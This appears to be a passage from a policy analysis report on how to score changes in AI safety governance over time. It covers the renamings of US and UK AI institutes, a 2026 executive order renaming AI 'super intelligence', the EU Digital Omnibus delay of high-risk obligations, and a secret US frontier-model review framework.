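| By August 13, 2026 | None | No permanent director |
| August 19, 2026 | None | Commerce weakens its scientific integrity policy |
| September 29–October 12, 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Plan to move three officials reported on October 12 |

In the UK, the name and mandate changed on the same day, and the same minister announced both. In the US, the table lists seven changes in capacity after the first renaming, and only the last came within a month of a name change. Even that match is weaker than it looks, because White House involvement had apparently begun in the spring. Seven events are too few for a statistical test, and another coder might split or merge some of them. But the largest losses, of the director and of public reports, came while the name stayed the same.

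In May 2025 the US had an AI Safety Institute. Later, a center without "safety" in its name gained access to models from three more companies. In November 2026 the US had a CAISSI with no permanent director and no public reports. Comparing only May 2025 with November 2026 would wrongly suggest that dropping "safety" had led to the decline.

A crude measure of framing would do no better. Suppose a coder gives each body one point for having "safety" in its name. The UK's score falls from 1 to 0 in February 2025, and the US score does the same in June. The measure records the same change in both countries, even though their testing bodies' work diverged. Both scores then stay at 0 throughout 2026, so the measure also misses that the American body stopped publishing that year.

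### Executive Order 14434 and the keyword count

The order behind the second renaming is a useful comparison because it changes wording and little else. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), or Executive Order 14434, applies to letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other official material. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley, explains that the order is not retroactive, so existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

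The order also keeps the old meaning by defining "super intelligence" as anything the existing statute counts as "artificial intelligence", which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A simple spam filter could qualify. In ordinary usage, superintelligence has a much narrower meaning, a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

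This is close to a controlled test for a coder. If a series moves after September 29, 2026 only because federal officials changed their vocabulary, the series was already partly measuring vocabulary.

A hypothetical agency publishes 50 documents about AI each month, and its work is the same in September and November. In September, all 50 use "artificial intelligence" or "AI". By November, 30 use only "super intelligence", 15 mix the old and new terms, and 5 use only the old ones.

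| Search | September | November | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" or "AI" | 50 | 20 | Down 60% |
| "Super intelligence" | 0 | 45 | A surge from nothing |
| Any of the three | 50 | 50 | None |

The first search would suggest that the agency had lost interest in AI, and the second that it had become preoccupied with machines smarter than people. Searching for all the terms corrects the total, but someone still has to read the documents to measure how often officials discuss superintelligence in the ordinary sense, because only a few of the matches use the word that way.

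Documents that mix the two terms are common. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a program to secure the AI supply chain, calls it the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names or descriptions. The abbreviation "SI" is also ambiguous because it is the standard abbreviation for the International System of Units. Searching for it on the website of NIST, which looks after measurement standards, would return pages about units such as the kilogram and metre.

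NIST's general page on AI dates from June 2, 2017. By the afternoon of September 30, 2026, the day after Trump signed the order, the agency had retitled it *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page's record still gives 2017 as the date of creation. A program that collects federal pages and sorts them by that date would date NIST's work on super intelligence to nine years before the order. The same page links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", which has kept its name. Renaming can therefore distort the time series before the order as well as after it, and only archived copies of the pages show what officials wrote at the time.

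The break also affects only some governments. On September 30, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government adopted, Giella reports. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would keep the term too and reserve "SI" for systems near or past the threshold of real superintelligence. A chart comparing federal and Californian documents by keyword would show a sharp split at the end of September 2026. Some of that split might reflect the two governments' real disagreements about AI, but the chart would not show how much.

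Because the order reuses the statutory definition, a coder can treat the two terms as the same in executive branch documents from September 29 onward and separately record which one officials used. That rule should end if Congress adopts a narrower definition of "super intelligence", because the terms would no longer be interchangeable.

### The case that names matter in themselves

There is a serious argument that a new name can change what a testing body is able to do, although this report has so far counted renaming only as framing. Few people outside the body see its work plan, but its name is one of the first things they learn about it, and they may reasonably take it as a hint about what the government wants. A researcher who cares about catastrophic risk might not apply to a center for "innovation". A company might expect gentler questions from one, and other governments might stop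 sending their safety specialists to meet its staff. If enough people act on the hint, the body's capacity changes even if the government orders nothing further.

Politicians choose names with an audience in mind. Kyle told Parliament's science committee that "security" brought the institute into line with what the public expected of it. FedScoop interpreted the first American renaming as a sign of a shift from safety toward rapid development, though it reported that the institute's tasks had not changed. According to Stanciuc, Trump polled his social media followers on "super intelligence" versus "superior intelligence", and the winner got 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

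There is also evidence that the audience responds. The copy of Executive Order 14434 that Trump posted had the signatures of six technology leaders, including the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that Elon Musk said his company SpaceXAI would change its name to match. Newsom answered the federal order with one of his own within a day, so he probably didn't think the word was trivial. Inside the government, Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". That gives officials a reason to comply beyond following house style, and Giella found that they mostly did comply.

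But nearly all of these people responded to the wording only with words of their own. Signing a document or choosing a new company name takes little effort, and Newsom's order did not change how any model was tested. The stronger claim would need evidence that a renaming changed who worked for a testing body or what companies and other governments let it do.

The American center went from two agreements with companies to five after it dropped "safety" from its name. The friendlier name may have encouraged companies to sign, but the increase doesn't support the argument that names send signals, because the same argument could have been used to explain a decrease. Other explanations are at least as good. Axios reported that the White House was already considering more oversight of new models when the agreements appeared, and a company that expects compulsory checks has a reason to volunteer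 for friendly ones.

The evidence on staff is even harder to interpret. ABC News mentions departures from the center, but people there had also seen two directors leave, their reports withheld, and control drift toward the White House. Any of these is a stronger reason to quit than a new name. The most useful data would be monthly applications and resignations around June 3, 2025, when the name changed but the tasks did not. If applications from safety researchers fell that summer, but not at similar institutes elsewhere, that would support the argument that the new name put them off.

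The American institute did not attend the Paris summit, about four months before it was first renamed, so other governments already had a clearer hint of its position than the new name gave them.

New vocabulary can also create work without changing anyone's legal duties. Wiley expects "super intelligence" to appear in federal guidance and purchasing documents while state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programs still refer to AI. A contractor would then have to check that a requirement using one term covers its policy using the other. That is far less work than a duty to test a model would create, and a score of 0 on the obligation track would be right unless an agency begins to treat the two terms differently.

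A name can still help predict what an institute will do, even if it has no effect of its own. The American record on this is mixed. Anyone going by the June 2025 name would have expected less testing over the following year and been surprised by the agreements of May 2026. The unchanged list of tasks was a better guide until June 2026, when public reports ended without any name or mission statement having announced it.

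## Is a postponed obligation a weaker one?

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 1, 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. On July 27, 2026, six days before the largest stage was due, an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more. Nobody had to obey those rules yet, so the postponement counts as no change under the day-after test, but it changed what companies had to do from August 2, 2026, and may have permanently removed the duties for some systems.

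### The timetable before and after

The table compares the original dates of application with the current ones, which come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Obligations | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful uses; AI literacy of staff | February 2, 2025 | The same |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | The same |
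| Transparency, such as marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | The same, but December 2, 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Act lists stand-alone high-risk systems by their use, for example in hiring, lending, education or policing. High-risk AI in products is either a safety component of a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device, or such a product itself.

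Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before the sale, it has to identify and reduce the risks to applicants, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and design the software so that a recruiter can oversee it. The software has to be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The company also needs a quality management system and has to assess the software against the Act's requirements. It can do this assessment itself, because among stand-alone systems only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside inspector. After the sale, it has to monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents.

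The amendment postponed the three sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out these requirements. The rules on assessment and registration are in a different section, which formally began to apply in August 2026. These rules have no practical effect until the classification rules apply, so a coder who works by section number would record duties that do not yet bind anyone.

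The amendment is the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). An omnibus is a law that changes many provisions at once.

| Date | Step | Effect on the obligation track |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2025 | The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the Omnibus | None |
| May 7, 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text | None |
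| June 16, 2026 | Parliament votes for it | None |
| June 29, 2026 | The Council approves it | None |
| July 24, 2026 | The EU publishes it | None |
| July 27, 2026 | It enters into force | The scheduled series changes |
| August 2, 2026 | The old date for stand-alone systems passes | The applied series does not rise as planned |

Secondary sources are unreliable on these dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives May 29 as the day of adoption, but the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) is dated June 29. Digital Policy Alert gives the correct day for the Council's approval, but a coder who used it as the date of the change would record the change in the scheduled series four weeks early. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the dates of publication and entry into force.

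Dating the change to the date of the Commission's proposal would be a worse mistake, because the proposal's terms differed from those of the final law, which has only fixed dates. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, explains that the Commission wanted power to start the duties early if technical standards were ready, with six months' notice for stand-alone systems and a year's for products.

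### A rise that did not happen

In the illustrative series, the duties on stand-alone systems form one package and the duties on AI in products form another. Both bind AI developers, so each package scores 1 once it applies, with weight and scope set to 1.

| Date | Originally planned | Applied series |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2, 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| August 2, 2027 | 2 | 0 |
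| December 2, 2027 | 2 | 1 |
| August 2, 2028 | 2 | 2 |

The applied series never falls, as in the earlier invented example. A chart without the planned line would show the EU tightening its rules on schedule in December 2027 and August 2028.

In the scheduled series, the size of the loss depends on the fixed day.

| Fixed day | Score on July 26, 2026 | Score on July 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | 2 | 0 |
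| January 1, 2028 | 2 | 1 |
| August 2, 2028 | 2 | 2 |

Even with all three rows, a reader has no sense of how much was lost overall. For that, a coder can work out the share of a duty's planned life that the delay takes away:

share lost = months of delay / months from the old date of application to the end of the period

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products.

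| Period ends | Stand-alone systems | AI in products |
|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | 16 of 24 months (67%) | 12 of 12 months (100%) |
| August 2030 | 16 of 48 months (33%) | 12 of 36 months (33%) |
| August 2036 | 16 of 120 months (13%) | 12 of 108 months (11%) |

The loss shrinks as the period gets longer, and over a century it would be close to nothing. That result is reasonable only if the Act stays in force for decades and every month counts equally, and either assumption could be wrong. In November 2025, Caroli asked how anyone could know whether the framework would still be relevant two years later, given how often politicians say that AI moves too fast for regulators. If the EU replaces the Act in 2030, the delay will have removed a third of the time that the duties on stand-alone systems would have applied. August 2030 is therefore a better default end date than 2036, although any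 end date is a guess about how long the law will last.

### Systems that may never have to comply

The calculation assumes that every system has to comply once the new date arrives, but many will not have to. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The original law set the cut-off for this exemption at August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus moves it to the new dates of application.

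Suppose the hiring software goes on sale in March 2027. Under the original law, it would have had to comply from its first day on the market. Now the postponement works as an exemption, because the software does not have to comply in March and will not have to in December 2027 either, as long as the company leaves the design unchanged. The company can also keep selling new copies, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU specified that one lawful sale of a type and model before the cut-off covers later units of the same design.

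The size of the exemption depends on how many systems companies launch during the 16-month delay and how often they redesign them. For example, of 100 stand-alone systems in use in August 2030, companies might have launched 40 before August 2026, 20 during the delay, and 40 afterward.

| Older systems redesigned by 2030 | Covered under the old dates | Covered under the new dates | Change in scope |
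|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | −0.20 |
| Half | 80 | 70 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the scheduled series for August 2028 stays level only if scope stays at 1. AI companies revise their products often, so the last row is more plausible for AI than it would be for lifts or toys. But the exemption gives these companies a reason to keep changes small, or to describe them as small.

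High-risk systems meant for use by public authorities are a partial exception. Their providers and the authorities using them have to comply by August 2, 2030, however old the system is, and the Omnibus didn't change that date. A benefits office therefore can't keep using an old system indefinitely without complying, though a private employer might.

### What else the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI is best known for postponing obligations, but it made dozens of amendments to the AI Act, some of them stricter than the old text. Digital Policy Alert gives the high-risk testing rules one entry and the new bans another, although the Council adopted both in a single vote. A coder should also record such changes separately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes this easier by printing the whole Act with additions in green and deletions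 in red.

| Change | Takes effect | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| New bans | December 2, 2026 | Obligations up |
| AI literacy | July 27, 2026 | Obligations down |
| Marking AI-generated content | December 2, 2026 for older systems | Four-month postponement, now over |
| Registration of systems judged not high-risk | December 2, 2027 | Obligations slightly down, in the scheduled series only |
| Simpler paperwork for smaller firms | With the high-risk duties | Obligations slightly down, in the scheduled series only |
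| AI in machinery | By August 2, 2028 | Replacement, not yet written |
| Powers of the AI Office | August 2, 2026 | Capacity up |

The new bans prohibit companies from marketing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Some of this conduct was already criminal, so the bans are less stringent than their text suggests, but the duty to build safeguards into a general tool is new.

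The change to the AI literacy duty is the only item in the table that weakened an obligation that already applied. Since February 2025, companies had had to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, without having to guarantee any individual a particular level. According to Caroli, the Commission had wanted to go further and replace the companies' duty with encouragement from governments. The illustrative formula doesn't capture the final change because the duty still binds the same companies, so a coder has to lower the weight, say from 1 to 0.5, and give the reason. The practical loss may have been small, since authorities were not due to start enforcing the duty until August 2, six days after the softer version from Parliament and the Council took effect.

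**Marking AI-generated content.** The duty to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. Providers of older systems had until December 2 to comply (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), so scope was below 1 for four months. After this grace period, older systems had to meet the same duty, unlike those covered by the high-risk exemption.

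A company that decides its system performs too minor a task to count as high-risk, even though it is used in a high-risk field, must still register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed ending that requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it but cut the required items of information from nine to seven, and one of the items they removed was a summary of the company's reasons for its decision. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but journalists and researchers can't. This supports the complaint in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a summary of a joint analysis with eight other civil society groups, that outsiders will find it harder to check such decisions.

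Small firms have to meet the same safety requirements as before, although news coverage sometimes calls the provisions for them exemptions. They get a simplified documentation form, and all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies can now use a simpler quality management system that the Act had reserved for the very smallest firms. These changes leave the scope of the obligations the same and reduce their weight a little. Caroli notes that extending some of the benefits to slightly larger firms raises their reach from about 98% of EU companies to about 99%.

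The Act's main high-risk rules no longer cover AI in industrial machines. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. Until it does, manufacturers' future duty exists only as an instruction to the Commission, so its bindingness for that date in the scheduled series falls from 1 to 2/3. It should return to 1 when the Commission's rules enter into force, if they are as demanding as the old ones. AlgorithmWatch doubts they can be, because machinery law deals with physical safety and was not designed for harms such as worker monitoring.

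The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now has sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, including cases where two companies in one group divided the work. It also has sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to systems and impose fines, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. Its mandate has clearly grown. The Omnibus also includes a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no figure, so the entries for budget and staff should stay at "unknown".

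Adding these changes together would be unwise because the totals depend on a weighting that is hard to defend. If the new bans count as one duty worth +1 and the softer literacy duty as −0.5, and the smaller items are ignored, the applied series rises by 0.5 between July and December 2026, as if the Omnibus had tightened the Act. The scheduled series for August 2, 2027 falls by 1.5, and the one for August 2, 2028 rises by 0.5. All three results depend on giving a ban on two kinds of image the same weight as the entire set of duties for medical, hiring and policing systems.

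### The rules for the most advanced models

Readers who care mainly about frontier safety should look at a part of the Act that the Omnibus barely touched. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have to document how they built each model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties:

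- They have to test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- They have to assess and reduce risks on the scale of the whole EU.
- They have to report serious incidents.
- They have to protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, as planned. The Omnibus doesn't change what they require or when they apply. In the applied series, they score 1 before and after July 27, and the start of enforcement is recorded in its own column.

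Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. The Commission used to have the power to approve such a code formally by a legal act, but the Omnibus replaced that power with a published assessment of whether the code is adequate. This change doesn't affect the score, because the duties bind companies whether or not they sign the code.

The delay can still affect a frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool or medical software, but only for that product. The developer must still test the underlying model. A coder who tracks only duties on frontier developers would therefore record almost no loss from the Omnibus, plus a stronger regulator, while one who tracks protection for job applicants would record a loss of at least 16 months.

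### Missing standards or deregulation?

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU attributed the delay to late technical standards for high-risk systems and to lateness in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to supervise those systems.

The first reason is factually sound. Harmonised standards are technical specifications, and the law presumes that a company following them complies with the matching requirements. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. They had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed the delay, so it is hard to dismiss the problem as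 a pretext invented afterward.

Missing standards may not justify a delay. Caroli, who worked on the original Act for Parliament, points out that standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. The Act needs national authorities far more than it needs standards. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of inspection companies, saying that many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. Without them, Taidi said, outside inspectors can't get official recognition and the system can't fully function.

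That argument works well for AI in products, where outside inspection is common. It is weaker for stand-alone systems, which got the longer delay, because most of their providers assess themselves. The rules for general-purpose models also weaken the official case. They began on time in August 2025 without any harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It pointed companies to the code of practice instead. Defenders of the delay could fairly reply that negotiating a code with Brussels is feasible for a few large developers but not for thousands of firms in health care, education and banking.

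AlgorithmWatch and its partners see the Omnibus as deregulation presented as simplification. They argue that the Commission should have sped up the standards and guidance, and that reopening the law before it applied taught powerful companies to treat implementation as a second chance to weaken rules. The other changes give this some support. Late standards can explain why the hiring software got 16 more months, but not the deletion of a company's reasons from a public database. The Omnibus was also part of a broader program that AI standards did not cause. It was one of ten simplification packages the Commission had put forward since February 2025, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service.

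Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo argues that the Omnibus moved the deadlines but left the difficult requirements in place, so companies stay uncertain for longer. Parliament was similarly divided, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Several groups on the right and center thought the simplification didn't go far enough, while the Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

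The official reason explains why there was some delay, but not convincingly why it was so long or why cuts came with it. Whether the reason is good does not affect the score, because the same duties apply on the same days either way. The word "simplification" and the lawmakers' assurance that the Omnibus would not reduce the level of protection belong in the framing track.

However, the shortage of authorities affects how to interpret the score. Had the duties begun in August 2026, some countries would have had nobody to enforce them. The planned line would have risen to 1 while practice lagged behind, so the 16 months overstate what applicants lost. They did lose something, because many companies obey a law before anyone inspects them, and a company that expects inspections later has a reason to keep its records in order now.

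### How to score the risk of a second delay

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties once, so companies may reasonably wonder whether it will do so again. Raposo warns that a provider who lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack it at the new deadline. That is a serious possibility, with one standard finished about thirteen months before the duties on stand-alone systems begin. On November 27, 2026, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). More openness could improve the standards but is unlikely to speed them up.

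Caroli objected to the Commission's original plan because it tied the starting date to the standards, giving companies that wanted more time a reason to slow the standards down. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive, but not all of it, because companies have now seen that missing standards can lead to a new law that postpones the dates.

One way to include the risk is to multiply. If *p* is the probability of a second delay and *d* its length in months, the expected share of the duties on stand-alone systems lost by August 2030 is

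(16 + *p* × *d*) / 48

With an invented 30% chance of another 12-month delay, the result is (16 + 3.6) / 48, or 41%. The true figure will be 58% if the second delay happens and 33% if it doesn't, so 41% is certain to be wrong. It would also bring a coder's political judgment into a series that otherwise records what the law requires. Two coders who agreed on every line of the Act could publish different scores because they disagreed about the chance of another delay.

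The scheduled series should therefore follow the law as it stands and code the duties on stand-alone systems as 1 from December 2, 2027 onward. A forecast can go in a separate column, with its date and its author's name. That column is worth having because a company that expects another delay may stop preparing, and then argue in 2027 that it needs more time.

The coder can also watch for dated evidence. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by late March 2027 to have it in force before December 2. A bill that changed only the dates could move faster, and Caroli thought one might pass in a couple of months. If spring passes without a proposal, a second postponement would therefore be less likely but still possible. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on overlaps with product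 law by August 1, 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by September 2. If it misses those deadlines, the coder should record the misses as events on the Commission's own duties, and a forecaster should raise *p*.

### The AI Liability Directive

A withdrawn proposal should be coded differently from a postponed law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI output behind the harm, which is otherwise hard for an outsider to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

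This withdrawal changes nothing in the obligation track, because the directive was never adopted. The coder lists it with the other proposals, beside the American reporting rule that the Commerce Department never finished. Even if Parliament and the Council had adopted the directive, claimants could not have used it until member states wrote it into national law. Critics often cite the withdrawal, along with the Omnibus, as proof that the EU is retreating from AI regulation, and it may be good evidence of political direction.

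The entry needs a note that people could still sue under national law and under the EU's general product liability rules, which were revised in 2024 to cover software. The Commission's announcement did not change the rights of someone harmed by a faulty AI system. By contrast, an applicant rejected by hiring software in September 2026 lacked protections that, until July 27, EU law was due to provide by that month.

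## Which events belong in the series besides the well-known reversals?

The revocation, the renamings and the postponement are in the series because people already called them reversals. A list built that way can only go down. If *e* is the size of each event, a coder who keeps only the cuts is adding up

min(*e*₁, 0) + min(*e*₂, 0) + … + min(*e*ₙ, 0)

and that sum never rises above zero, whatever governments do. It has the opposite fault to the running count of AI laws, which can't fall. Suppose a government drops a duty worth 0.40 in spring and adds one worth 0.60 in autumn. It has tightened its policy by 0.20, and the list of reversals shows a cut of 0.40.

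Statisticians call this selection bias, and it would seriously distort the American series. In 2026 the administration that had revoked the Biden order set up a review of frontier models, signed a safety accord with the companies and told them to report incidents. It's debatable how much these steps matter, but a coder can't assess that after leaving them out.

### A rule that ignores direction

An act goes into the series if it meets three conditions:

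1. An official body issued or adopted it, on a day (or within a range of days) that the coder can establish.
2. It creates, changes or ends a demand on people who build, test, sell, buy, use or oversee AI systems, or officials say that it does.
3. The demand concerns the safety or security of AI.

The series includes events that tighten, cut or replace a policy, and the same criteria apply to all three. Bills and drafts go in the proposals column without a score. The coder has to search the same sources for every month, such as official journals and the pages of the same few offices, because a search that starts from news stories about rollbacks will find mostly rollbacks and miss other changes.

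Inaction counts only where a government has publicly committed to a specific act, since the list of things governments haven't done is endless. The coder enters the commitment, and then the day it fell due or lapsed.

The rule includes events that few people would think to list. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 that directs national security agencies to ensure the AI they adopt is reliable, steerable and controllable. The memorandum binds government, so it scores 0.67. It may also replace Biden's national security memorandum, whose value has been "unknown" since March 2025, so a coder should check the new text for a clause that ends the old one.

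According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, apparently through the export controls described earlier. It made this binding demand some time between June 2 and July 9, 2026. If 15 companies are the intended targets, the demand's scope is 1/15 and its score is 0.07. That looks too small for an order to take a product away from its users, and a coder could defend a higher weight. Either way, the demand is a tightening that a list of reversals would omit.

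### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its third section, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers and to "develop and maintain" a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

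Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to its last clause.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's planned release to trusted partners. News reports described them as coming before the public release, which can be much later. If a company plans to give a model to a few banks on June 1 and to the public in September, the government's 30 days fall in May.

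| Provision | Whom it binds | June 3 | August 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain classified benchmarks | Government | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Design the framework | Government | 0.67 | 0 (finished) |
| Give early access to covered models | Nobody; voluntary | 0 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Get a license before release | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The total falls from 1.33 to between 0.67 and 1.00, so the series shows a loosening in the week when officials finished building the review. The formula is at fault because it stops counting a one-time task once it is complete and gives the result less weight than the task. If the drafting task has a weight of 0.25, the total starts at 0.83 and could rise or fall. Since nobody relaxed anything that week, a coder should at least attach a note to the August entry.

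### The order Trump didn't sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he cancelled. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump said the order might endanger the United States' lead over China. The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, and the signed order gave it 30. When the signed order appeared, O'Brien noted that 30 days was shorter than some in the industry had expected, and that it wasn't clear how else the two texts differed.

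The June 2 executive order counts as a small voluntary addition, because it asked developers for up to 30 days and no executive order in force the day before asked for any. The draft's 90 days never had any force, so a coder who used them as the baseline would wrongly record a reduction of two-thirds.

The series therefore lists an unsigned draft as a proposal, with a date but no score, alongside the reporting rule that the Commerce Department never finished. The cancellation still gets an entry in the framing track, dated May 21, because a president's public reason for not signing is a stated aim. So does the June 2 post in which the White House insisted that the government was not overseeing all new models.

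The draft can also help explain the series, since it suggests that the administration considered asking for more and decided against it. But that is part of the bargaining, which does not itself change what companies are required to do.

### How to score a text that nobody can read

The administration met its August 1 deadline for the framework. Two days later, an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

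In August, a selected group of technology companies got a preview of the White House's framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organizations from left and right wrote to ask for the framework's publication. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Five days later, Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages of records that the government had released after a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The records revealed very little, and the administration later refused to hand over the key documents.

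A coder could respond to all this by entering "unknown" and moving on, but the order itself settles one of the factors. It authorizes only a voluntary framework, so bindingness is 1/3, whatever the secret text contains. Scope and application are the real unknowns:

score = 1 × 1/3 × scope × application

Neither can go below 0 or above 1, so the score lies between 0 and 0.33. It is probably near the lower end, because a developer that hasn't seen a framework can hardly take part in it. On the strict reading, a voluntary measure scores 0 whether or not it is secret.

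Marcus instead reads the framework as a way of evaluating which frontier models companies can release. If that were right, the framework would in effect be a license, with a bindingness of 1. The clause ruling out mandatory licensing is strong evidence against this reading. The suspension of Anthropic's model is some evidence for it, because it showed that officials have other powers to stop a company and are willing to use them. But an order made under those powers is a separate event with its own legal basis and date, so the coder should enter each order when it happens and not change the framework's bindingness.

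The classified threshold is a worse problem than the unpublished text. Changing a threshold in a public rule, such as Biden's 10²⁶ operations, requires a published amendment, which gives the coder a date. The NSA director can change the boundary of "covered frontier model" without publishing anything, so the scope of the review could double or halve without producing an event to code.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes that federally funded research centers check the work. In an interview with O'Brien, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the government could use this discretion against companies it is fighting with. As long as the threshold is secret, the series has to record scope as a range.

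### Did the old reporting duty come back?

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo" what it had dismantled in its first year. If he is right, the order is a replacement, and the coder should compare it with the provision revoked in January 2025, which instructed the Commerce Department to collect safety reports from developers.

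| | Reporting, 2023 order | Early access, 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Bindingness | Commerce had to require reports | Agencies have to offer a framework; developers may decline |
| Which models | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, a public figure | Those above a classified level of cyber capability |
| What government gets | Training plans, security measures, test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
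| Risks in view | Security and public health, including biological weapons | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Effect on release | None | None required |

Warner is about half right. The new arrangement offers the government something the old one did not, because testers with access to a model can look for things its developer missed or left out of a report. A month is a short time for testing, but it is more useful than reading a summary. However, the new review covers a narrower subject, and would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

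The new arrangement is clearly less binding. The Congressional Research Service points out that its voluntary structure leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The old order instructed Commerce to compel reluctant developers, though Commerce had sent only one survey by the time the order ended.

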